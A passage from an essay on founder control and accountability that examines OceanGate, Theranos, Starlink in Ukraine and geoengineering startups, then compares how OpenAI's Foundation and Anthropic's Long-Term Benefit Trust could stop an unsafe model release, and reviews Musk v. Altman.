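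The engineer's refusal may have saved lives, but that protection ended when he left. OceanGate gave its second hull only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before taking paying passengers to the Titanic at about 3,840 metres. In July 2022 people aboard heard a loud bang near the end of a dive. Sensors showed that the hull behaved differently afterwards, but nobody at OceanGate analysed the readings properly. Managers sent home a contractor who raised this and other concerns. The company then left the Titan outdoors for much of a Newfoundland winter and did not buy a cover for which it had been quoted $1,750. By 2023 it had no director of engineering and was so short of money that it asked staff to defer their salaries.

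The Coast Guard had legal authority over the Titan, because American rules require a certificate for any submersible carrying even one paying passenger. OceanGate called its passengers "mission specialists", did not register the vessel in any country and took it to international waters. In 2017 an employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist warned Rush that the planned dives would be illegal. The employee testified that Rush said he would buy a congressman if the Coast Guard confronted him.

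The rules that Rush evaded were weak. The US Coast Guard was using submersible guidance from 1993 and had no specialist unit, and international standards were voluntary. The guidance also limited the passenger submersibles that the Coast Guard inspected to a depth of 150 feet, so a company that wanted to visit the Titanic had no ordinary way to get a certificate. *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), criticised both OceanGate's engineering and inadequate American regulation. Smellie (2026) reported in *Safety board report says Titan submersible operated with no federal oversight* that Canada's transport department knew the uncertified vessel was operating out of St. John's but did not oversee it.

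No regulator stopped the dives before the submersible imploded. OceanGate then closed down, and the Coast Guard investigators wrote that they would have recommended referring Rush to prosecutors if he had survived.

The passengers were OceanGate's customers, so their deaths do not count as third-party harm. They had signed a waiver that mentioned death nine times and said no regulator had certified the vessel. But consent offers little protection when the company asking for it misdescribes the risk. The waiver credited the Titan with almost 90 dives, although the hull they boarded had made only 35 when OceanGate wrote that figure.

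### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised to run a full range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. According to the ABA Journal, the company's analyser could perform only a small number of the tests Theranos sold, and the company ran most of them on other manufacturers' machines.

Holmes had much stronger formal control than Rush appears to have had. According to the journalist John Carreyrou, each of her shares carried 100 votes from late 2013. At that ratio, a founder needs just under 1% of the equity for a majority, and Holmes owned about half. Her directors included two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, but few people with the expertise to evaluate a blood test. Even a well-informed board could not have removed her for good, because she could have used her votes to replace the directors.

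Laboratory staff saw the problems first. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, a board member's grandson, found that the analysers were failing quality checks. Shultz told Holmes in 2014 and resigned after her deputy, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, scornfully dismissed his concerns. Cheung also resigned. The laboratory's director, Adam Rosendorff, later testified that he too had warned Holmes about unreliable results before he left that year. Theranos's lawyers threatened Shultz after he spoke to Carreyrou, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence.

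These employees could not stop the testing, but the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) could, because every American clinical laboratory needs its certificate. Cheung wrote to the agency in September 2015. Its inspectors visited that autumn, and in January 2016 they reported that problems at Theranos's California laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. The company voided two years of results from its own analysers. In July CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years. In October Theranos announced it would close its laboratories.

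The inspectors were effective, but by the time they acted, Theranos had been selling tests to the public since 2013. It could do so partly because the Food and Drug Administration did not generally review tests that a laboratory developed for its own use. Secrecy delayed the discovery further. Carreyrou reported that when an inspector came in 2013, Theranos did not show her the room that held its own analysers.

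In March 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), acting on behalf of investors, accused Theranos, Holmes and Balwani of raising more than $700 million through "an elaborate, years-long fraud" (SEC, *Elizabeth Holmes, et al. and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani*, 2018). Holmes settled without admitting the claims. Korosec (2018) reported in *Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes Charged With Massive Fraud By SEC* that she paid $500,000, returned 18.9 million shares and converted her extra-vote shares into ordinary ones. The Los Angeles Times (2018) noted that the settlement ended her voting control but left her as chief executive for the time being. By then Theranos had not tested patients for well over a year.

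In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. A judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in February 2025. On the patient charges, the jury had to decide whether she had deliberately cheated the people who bought the tests, so the acquittals do not mean the tests were reliable. The verdict fits a pattern in company law, which gives investors better remedies than anyone else a company harms.

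### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine came to depend on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in an emergency. As Russia invaded in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled another satellite network. Ukraine's digital minister appealed to Elon Musk on Twitter, and SpaceX switched on Starlink within hours. The terminals were small and portable, and no competitor could offer anything similar on the same scale. Military units then planned their operations around the service. An analyst explained in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) that Starlink antennas on sea drones, for instance, let operators steer the drones and identify targets by video. By the time Ukraine had reason to worry about relying on one company, it could hardly change supplier in the middle of a war.

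The most serious allegation is that Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut Starlink coverage in the Kherson region in late September 2022, when Ukrainian troops were advancing there. Reuters reported this in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the matter. The affected area included Beryslav, where Ukrainian forces were trying to surround Russian troops, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) added that surveillance drones lost their connections and long-range artillery units struggled to aim.

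SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate. Four months before it appeared, Musk had written that Starlink would never turn off its Ukrainian terminals, however much he disagreed with Ukraine's policy. Having three sources strengthens the report, but Reuters did not name them, and no order from Musk has become public. The military effect is hard to judge because Ukraine recaptured the city of Kherson in November 2022.

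SpaceX disputes that Musk withdrew Starlink coverage during one attack, but he admits refusing it for another, a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea, which Russia had occupied since 2014. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk first claimed that he had told engineers to switch off coverage near the coast to prevent the attack. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there, and that he had refused an emergency Ukrainian request for coverage because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major escalation of the war. Isaacson accepted the correction.

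Musk said he was using his power cautiously in Crimea because he feared that Russia might respond with nuclear weapons. Ukrainian officials replied that the ships he had spared went on to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities. Unlike delaying a new product, refusing or cutting off a service that soldiers depend on can do irreversible harm, so a founder who says no is not always making the safer choice.

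SpaceX's engineers could advise Musk, but nobody has reported that any of them refused an order. The Ukrainian government could only ask him for coverage. The American government had more leverage, through sanctions and as a major SpaceX customer, but in 2022 it had no contract that settled where Starlink would work in Ukraine. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it was buying Starlink services for the country. A contract can set conditions in advance and provide a remedy if the supplier breaks them, but Ukraine still depended on SpaceX, and the Pentagon kept the terms confidential.

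### Make Sunsets and Stardust

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The best-known method is to spread fine particles in the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. On a large scale, this could alter rainfall and damage the ozone layer, and it would affect people in every country whether or not they had agreed.

Luke Iseman and Andrew Song, the founders of Make Sunsets, did not ask for that agreement. Iseman described the company in Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters* as "a two-person startup with an RV as our main office". They fill balloons with sulphur dioxide, which forms reflective particles high in the atmosphere, and sell "cooling credits" to pay for the launches. After they released balloons in Mexico in 2022, the Mexican government announced plans to prohibit such experiments,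 and the company moved its launches to the United States.

Make Sunsets' launches have had a negligible direct effect on the climate. The company told the Environmental Protection Agency that it had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo released around 150 million times as much and cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius. Many researchers still oppose the launches, partly because they think a careless company will discredit more responsible work.

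Make Sunsets is a good example of the unilateralist's curse. If 20 groups could each afford to launch a balloon, and each independently had a 16% chance of mistakenly approving a launch (the figure used earlier), the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 97%. Replacing the founders of one company would hardly reduce that risk.

A small group can't control the climate with balloons alone. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) describes research that found rogue actors unlikely to gain control of the global temperature. But a well-funded company could develop the technology for a government that wanted to use it. In Politico's *The Strange and Totally Real Plan to Blot Out the Sun*, Janos Pasztor, a former United Nations climate adviser, worried that a billionaire close to a government, most likely the American one, might try geoengineering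 without consulting the rest of the world.

Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company, is much closer to having that capability. It raised $60 million in 2025 to build a complete system by 2030, using a particle of its own design. Its chief executive, the physicist Yanai Yedvab, says it will not deploy the system until governments authorise it, according to Heatmap's *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*. This policy is more cautious than Make Sunsets', but Stardust's investors have a reason to want governments to authorise deployment.

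Stardust has also been more secretive. In early 2025 it hired a firm to lobby Congress, but the firm did not disclose the work for months, which it blamed on a clerical error (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025, *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months*). SRM360's *Stardust*, a page in a register of outdoor experiments, lists the date, place and type of the company's tests as undisclosed. In April 2026 Stardust published 14 pages of safety guidelines for the field (Hiar, 2026, *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*). Yedvab has since promised to reveal what the particle is made of and let outsiders check the company's work (Irvine, 2026, *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*). Critics seem to have made Stardust more open, but the company still decides what it publishes and when.

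Neither company needs a licence designed for geoengineering. American law requires anyone who tries to modify the weather to report it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, but not to get permission. Iseman says Make Sunsets files these reports. In April 2025 the EPA demanded information about the balloons. Green Prophet reported that the founders answered with help from two former EPA lawyers and predicted that the agency would "stay out of our way". They were still launching balloons in February 2026. Tennessee and Florida have banned geoengineering, but Make Sunsets launches in California and Nevada. The EPA knows of no country that explicitly bans deployment.

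Stardust's legal position is harder to establish because outsiders don't know whether or where it has released particles. Its promise to wait for governments is company policy, which its leaders could change. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) warns that states and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage while the rules lag behind. Make Sunsets may run out of money before the law restrains it. In *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, Kloosterman (2026) reported in December that the company had 13 months of cash left.

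### Where the failures came from

| Case | What the founder could decide alone | What happened to objectors | Outside authority | What stopped or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OceanGate | Design, safety limits and whether to dive | OceanGate fired two directors of departments and sued one | US Coast Guard, which never inspected the Titan | The implosion |
| Theranos | Almost any company decision | Laboratory staff resigned, and lawyers threatened one | CMS for laboratories, SEC for investors | Loss of the laboratory certificate |
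| Starlink | Where the service worked | Musk refused Ukraine's request over Crimea | US government, with limited leverage in 2022 | A Pentagon contract in 2023 reduced the uncertainty |
| Make Sunsets | When and where to launch | Mexico's opposition led the company to move | EPA, whose power to stop it is untested | Nothing yet |
| Stardust | What to test and disclose | Critics won promises of openness | No dedicated regulator | It says it is waiting for governments |

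Founder control contributed to harm most clearly at OceanGate. Some of the company's employees recognised the danger, and in 2019 one of them delayed the Titanic dives. A mission director whom Rush could not overrule, or a board that heard directly from the engineers, might well have retired the second hull after the bang in 2022. Weak regulation let OceanGate operate, but many other submersible companies worked under the same rules without killing anyone.

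At Theranos, secrecy did more harm than Holmes's voting control. Because of her votes, directors and other investors could not remove her, but those who believed her had little reason to try. Once CMS inspectors saw the evidence, her votes could not stop them, because the agency did not need a shareholder's consent to close a laboratory. OSHA and the Coast Guard also had powers that Rush's votes could not block, but OSHA did not investigate and the Coast Guard never received the warning.

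The main problem with Starlink was that customers depended on it. A hired chief executive could have made the same choices about coverage, and Ukraine would have been just as exposed. Founder control made the decision personal and quick, so Ukraine's military planning depended on one man's view of the nuclear risk.

Weak regulation matters most in geoengineering, where a founder can act without unusual power inside a company. Shareholder votes and independent directors would do little to stop two people from launching a balloon. These checks could matter more at Stardust, where investors might press for faster deployment, but only governments can decide whether anyone may alter the climate.

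### The cases that never became famous

These examples are a biased sample, because people investigate and write about disasters far more often than avoided accidents. Suppose 1,000 companies build hazardous products, half of them under founder control, and ten companies in each half have a serious accident. If eight of the founders' accidents become famous but only two of the others do, founders will appear responsible for 80% of disasters even though both groups had the same accident rate. Companies without a founder in charge also fail badly. Hired executives ran Boeing when two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

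Founders who cancel a dangerous product are harder to find, because a quiet cancellation leaves no accident to investigate. One modest example is the climber Yvon Chouinard, whose company, Chouinard Equipment, was the largest American supplier of climbing hardware by 1970. Its main product was the piton, a steel spike that climbers hammered into cracks and later knocked out. Repeated use was breaking up the rock on popular routes. Chouinard and his business partner, Tom Frost, decided to phase pitons out, and in 1972 their catalogue urged customers to switch to aluminium wedges that left the rock intact.

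The two men owned the business, so no outside shareholder could make them keep selling their most important product. But the harm at stake was damage to rock rather than deaths, and dropping the product turned out to cost the company little because the wedges were soon selling faster than it could make them. Much of the story also comes from Chouinard himself.

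## Foundations and trusts set up to overrule founders

Yvon Chouinard and Tom Frost could drop their main product because they owned the whole business. When founders have raised billions of dollars, investors might not accept such a sacrifice, and the founders might not propose one. To protect their missions, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body that chooses most or all of the company's directors. OpenAI's is a charitable foundation and Anthropic's is a trust.

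### OpenAI's agreement with two states

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation and renamed its nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove every director without the other shareholders' agreement.

OpenAI needed the cooperation of Delaware and California to restructure, because state attorneys general supervise charities and its nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California. According to Stokel-Walker, a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general preserves the Foundation's power over the company's directors. It also explicitly authorizes the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general completed a separate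 review the same month.

According to Fried and Reiter, the Foundation can also veto major transactions, and OpenAI's directors must ignore investors' interests on safety and security matters. The directors therefore can't use profit to justify a dangerous release. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation only have to balance investors' interests against others.

Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit-law specialist, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to change the settlement. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised by such a request if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a reasonable valuation, and that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

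The Foundation's independence also depends on who sits on its board. When Fried and Reiter examined the board, all but one of its members were also directors of the company. The exception was Zico Kolter, a machine-learning researcher who chairs the safety committee. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

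Sharing directors helps the Foundation's board know what the company is doing. But a director who supported a release at the company would have to change position to oppose it at the Foundation. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation has a similar conflict. If halting a model cut OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the Foundation's stake would lose $2.6 billion in value, leaving the Foundation less to spend on charity.

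### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with five classes of shares, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits. The table draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which describes the final terms.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote a share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
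| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

The general vote covers most shareholder decisions, including the election of the other three directors. The founders control it through a single Class F share. They also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so their total vote is a little higher than 50.1%. New stock can't dilute the Class F share's voting power, which makes it much like the adjustable shares of Palantir's founders.

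According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the seven founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F share's votes, and if most of them can't agree, those votes follow the split among Class A votes. If Class A holders favoured a proposal by 60% to 40%, the overall vote would also be 60% to 40%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs three other founders to agree with him, whereas Musk and Zuckerberg don't need other founders' agreement.

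Class F ends once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. While three remain, any two of them could direct a majority of the general vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but doing so would not reduce their say over Class F. Founders with little money in the company would gain less from a dangerous release but also lose less if it went wrong.

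The Long-Term Benefit Trust uses its single Class T share to elect and remove four directors. Zinner notes that filling one of these seats requires additional approval. If whoever holds that approval withheld it, the trust could fill only three seats, one short of a board majority.

The trust has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal, and they choose new trustees by majority vote. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank.

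Class T has no expiry date, so the trust should outlast the founders' majority. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that once Class F is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Public shareholders would then control the general vote, but they would elect only a minority of the directors and would need years to replace all of that minority.

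### Who can dissolve the trust?

Fried and Reiter reported before the listing that Anthropic had a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of its stockholders end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. It is uncertain whether outside investors kept that power at the listing.

The charter in force in early October contained no such provision. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that Class T could become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several share classes consented. An earlier analysis, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, had also concluded that Class T would last until the trust chose to convert it. Any way to dissolve the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still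 described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

Anthropic then filed its plans for Class F and Class E. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from these plans that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties. Both accounts suggest that the founders' consent now matters, but neither establishes whether investors can still act without it.

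Whether investors could end the trust depends on which votes count. If ending it required two thirds of the general vote, Class A shareholders, who have 49.9% of that vote, could never succeed if the founders voted against them. The founders would need only another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of the Class A votes, and they already own some of those shares. The trustees would then answer mainly to the founders, even though the rule was meant to make them answer to investors. If the rule counted only Class A shares, investors might still be able to end the trust themselves.

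If removing the trust also required employees' consent, staff who thought a founder was being reckless could protect it by voting against removal, a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. But OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023, and employees who own shares gain from fast growth, so their votes could instead help a founder remove the trustees.

### A profitable model that staff consider unsafe

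Suppose each company finishes a model that could earn $20 billion in a year. Safety staff believe it could help amateurs make a biological weapon, but the chief executive thinks they are exaggerating. The table shows who could stop the release.

| Who could stop it | Who can replace them | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** the chief executive, by refusing approval | The company's directors | What the Safety Advisory Group advised |
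| **OpenAI:** the company's directors, by overruling or dismissing the chief executive | The Foundation | Why the chief executive rejected that advice |
| **OpenAI:** the Safety and Security Committee, by ordering a halt | The Foundation's board | The test results and the objections of staff |
| **Anthropic:** the chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer, by refusing approval | The board, for the chief executive | The risk report and the objections of staff |
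| **Anthropic:** a majority of the board | The trust for four seats, the founders for three | Why the chief executive wants to go ahead |
| **Anthropic:** the trust, indirectly, by changing its directors | The trustees themselves | That a dispute exists, early enough to act |

OpenAI's structure provides the more direct route to overruling a founder, because its safety committee can order a halt without persuading the chief executive or the company's board. A chief executive who ignored the order would also break OpenAI's agreement with California. But Foundation directors, most of whom also serve the company, could weaken the committee by changing its membership.

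Anthropic's trustees have no equivalent power. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company gives them no authority over daily management or strategy under its prospectus. They would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected, and either could take longer than the launch. Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, are the two directors on the board's safety and risk committee. A worried employee might approach them first.

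A vacant board seat could also stop the trust from overruling the chief executive. In early October, according to loops, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, and the charter let the chief executive, Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, he would have had the deciding vote on his own proposal. The trust could prevent this by filling every vacancy quickly.

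If the trust's directors acted together, Anthropic's founders could not use the general vote to remove them. Four directors could dismiss Amodei and keep their seats, unless he and his allies ended the trust. Musk is less constrained than Anthropic's founders because he can immediately replace most of SpaceX's directors if they oppose him.

Either company's founders could still appeal to staff and investors, as Altman did in November 2023. Anthropic is better able to survive a costly halt than it was. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a private share sale, while about $70.7 billion of its commitments fell due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic could meet those commitments for a while without the new model's revenue, but later ones are far larger.

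### Guardians who do too little

The older criticism of mission guardians is that they will let founders do what they want. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and AI-law specialist Kevin Frazier called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Trustees now choose their own successors, but people often pick colleagues who think as they do, so the founders' early influence could last for years.

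The founders also continue to hear about new trustees before they are appointed. The trustees must give advance notice of appointments to the board's nominating and governance committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, its president and Dario's sister. She can sit on the committee because the trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", as SpaceX is. Although the notice does not give the founders a veto, it gives them a chance to object before the trustees decide.

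Defenders can point to the trustees' lack of financial interest. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements designed to keep them from having any stake in the company. A founder, an employee with shares or the OpenAI Foundation would lose money by blocking a $20 billion product, but a trustee would not. Trustees therefore have one less reason to give in, although they may still want to please the founders or avoid a public fight.

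The trust also changes who weighs the public's interests against investors'. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as Anthropic's main addition to the public benefit corporation. Shareholders would otherwise choose all the directors who do this weighing, but under the trust, people who gain nothing from Anthropic's profits choose most of them.

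The trustees may also know too little about AI safety. Anthropic wanted such expertise among them, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Bernanke's experience of financial crises may help him decide how much risk the public should bear, but it won't help him judge whether a model's safeguards work. For that, he would need advisers who can test the model and do not report to the chief executive.

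A foundation or trust's access to information probably matters more than its willingness to act. Suppose it learns about 30% of the unsafe releases a company plans and stops 90% of those. It prevents 27% of the total. If it stopped every unsafe release it learned about, it would still prevent only 30%. If it instead learned about 60% and still stopped 90% of those, it would prevent 54%.

Anthropic's charter requires it to warn the trust about some actions. As examples, loops gives transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that an earlier charter gave the trust five days to respond to a share transfer of that size. A public release on Anthropic's own servers would transfer neither the model nor the shares, so the most important decision in the example might not require a warning.

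OpenAI has made some progress on this problem, since Christiano can observe its board. But a board usually sees what managers choose to show it, as OceanGate's did. If the outside evaluators whom Amodei and Altman have promised to admit also reported directly to Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee, a chief executive could no longer keep a bad result from the people able to act on it.

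### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may be too timid, but they also worry about bold ones. They are concerned that guardians who choose their own successors, answer to no investor and gain nothing from good results can harm both the company and their own cause. They identify three companies whose guardians could override investors, and argue that two of them have suffered this kind of harm.

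When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a group of independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the ice-cream maker's "social mission" and brand integrity. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disputes in private.

In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's directors announced the end of the Israeli licence. Counter-boycotts followed, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and an activist investor intervened. The directors and Unilever sued each other, and Unilever's chief executive resigned. Unilever lost far more market value than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. Unilever overrode the directors in 2022 and spun off its ice-cream businesses in 2025, after which the directors could no longer impose costs on it.

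Fried and Reiter argue that when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they nearly wiped out the company's investors and may have made OpenAI less safe. They note that Sutskever and Murati, whom they count among its most safety-oriented researchers, later left to start competitors.

That second claim is hard to establish because it requires comparing what happened with what OpenAI would have become if the directors had left Altman alone, or if his dismissal had lasted. Fried and Reiter say the directors acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons", but the law firm WilmerHale found that safety concerns were not the cause. If WilmerHale was right, the episode shows how a guardian can mishandle a dismissal, but it is not an example of a guardian sacrificing profit for safety.

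Ben & Jerry's is a clearer example of a guardian defeating its own purpose, but it is only partly comparable to AI. Unilever could override the directors' decision, and continued ice-cream sales in Israel did not expose the public to a technological hazard. A safety committee that wrongly halted an AI model could also usually reverse its decision.

Both cases also support a different diagnosis, that the guardians had enough power to start a confrontation but too little to win it. Investors could not dismiss either group, which is why Fried and Reiter call them fully insulated. But Ben & Jerry's directors could not stop Unilever from supplying the licensee, and OpenAI's directors could not make staff work for a new chief executive. Better preparation and firmer powers might have prevented both failures, whereas making the guardians easier to dismiss would have weakened them further.

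Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure because its kill switch lets investors remove the trustees. They expect the threat of removal to deter the trustees from doing too much, and they expect investors to remove them if it doesn't. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had already criticised the same feature, because Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked.

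Investors would have most reason to use the kill switch when a halt was expensive, even if it was justified, because they would lose the profit from the release but would have suffered only part of the damage that the halt prevented. They could therefore use the switch against a guardian that was doing its job as well as against a foolish one.

A compromise would let investors remove the trustees without immediately cancelling their decisions. A halt could remain in force until the replacements had reviewed the evidence and published their reasons. Investors could remove trustees who repeatedly blocked harmless products, but they could not rush a dangerous one to market by firing whoever had stopped it. The review would need a deadline, because the delay would be expensive if the original trustees were wrong.

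### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Ben & Jerry's independent directors got their powers when the company was sold, and even those powers proved too weak. DeepMind's founders tried to secure more independence after selling to Google in 2014. Google had agreed to an ethics board when it bought the company, but did not disclose the board's members.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more autonomy from Google. The founders had considered a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they did not think one company should control the powerful AI they were trying to build. Google ended the talks that spring. Demis Hassabis told staff that a board composed mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of their work.

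Such a board might restrain Hassabis but was poorly suited to restraining Google. DeepMind's founders could bargain with their reputations and their researchers' loyalty, but Google already owned the laboratory and paid for its work. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, created their trust's special shares at the close of a funding round in 2023, when investors who disliked the arrangement could still decline to invest.

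## How courts and regulators can hold founders to account

A founder who can outvote investors and replace directors may still have to answer to a judge or a regulator. How much this restrains the founder depends on who can bring a case, how early they can bring it, and whether the founder or the company pays. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the best-known attempt to make a court enforce an AI company's founding purpose, failed because he brought it too late.

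### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, and by the time of the trial he had two main claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. He accused them of breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had taken money given for a particular charitable purpose and used it for something else, and of unjustly enriching themselves. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) had asked the judge to reject four counts, including the charitable trust claim, without a trial. Musk wanted up to $150 billion returned to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman dismissed, and the for-profit company dismantled, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026).

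The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyers argued that he had donated $38 million on the condition that OpenAI keep to its nonprofit mission. They relied partly on a 2015 message in which he told Altman, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical." They said Altman and Brockman later moved the nonprofit's staff and intellectual property into a business that made insiders rich. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

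OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had no conditions and that the nonprofit's stake in the company was now worth roughly $200 billion. They also argued that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Sarah Eddy said in her closing argument that any trust had ended in September 2020, when Musk stopped giving. Musk said Microsoft's $10 billion investment made him realise only in late 2022 that his co-founders had betrayed the charity.

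On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they never considered whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had breached it. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have sued was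 a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Even if Musk won the appeal, the court would probably send the case back for another trial.

The trial would not have settled whether OpenAI's technology was safe either. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about AI safety. She said a federal court might one day hear a case about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial". Musk's proposed remedy, unwinding OpenAI's restructuring, might even have removed a safeguard. The Next Web noted that it would have cast doubt on the safety conditions California's attorney general had attached to the restructuring.

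### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

A charity exists to benefit the public, but members of the public generally can't sue when it abandons its purpose. They lack standing, the right to bring a particular claim to court. State attorneys general can sue on their behalf. California also gives standing to a charity's own directors, officers and members, and to people with a contractual or property interest in its assets. Donors usually lose any say after giving, unless they attached enforceable conditions to the gift.

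Musk therefore needed to show that his donations had created a charitable trust. When Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025, she indicated that the whole case would depend on this question (Fortune, 2025). If a trust existed, she wrote, the balance "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs". If not, he had no standing. Commentators quoted in *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* thought she was sympathetic to his underlying complaint. The 2026 verdict did not settle the question, so other donors to nonprofit AI laboratories still don't know whether they could bring such a case.

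California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025 but obtained OpenAI's agreement on safety powers six months later. An attorney general doesn't have to prove that a donor attached conditions to a gift, and can bargain before a restructuring takes effect, when the company still wants something from the state. But attorneys general have many other charities to supervise, and they may settle for less than a determined donor would. They have this power over OpenAI only because it began as a charity. Anthropic, Meta and xAI started as businesses, so charity law gives nobody similar power over them.

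### The duty to watch for danger

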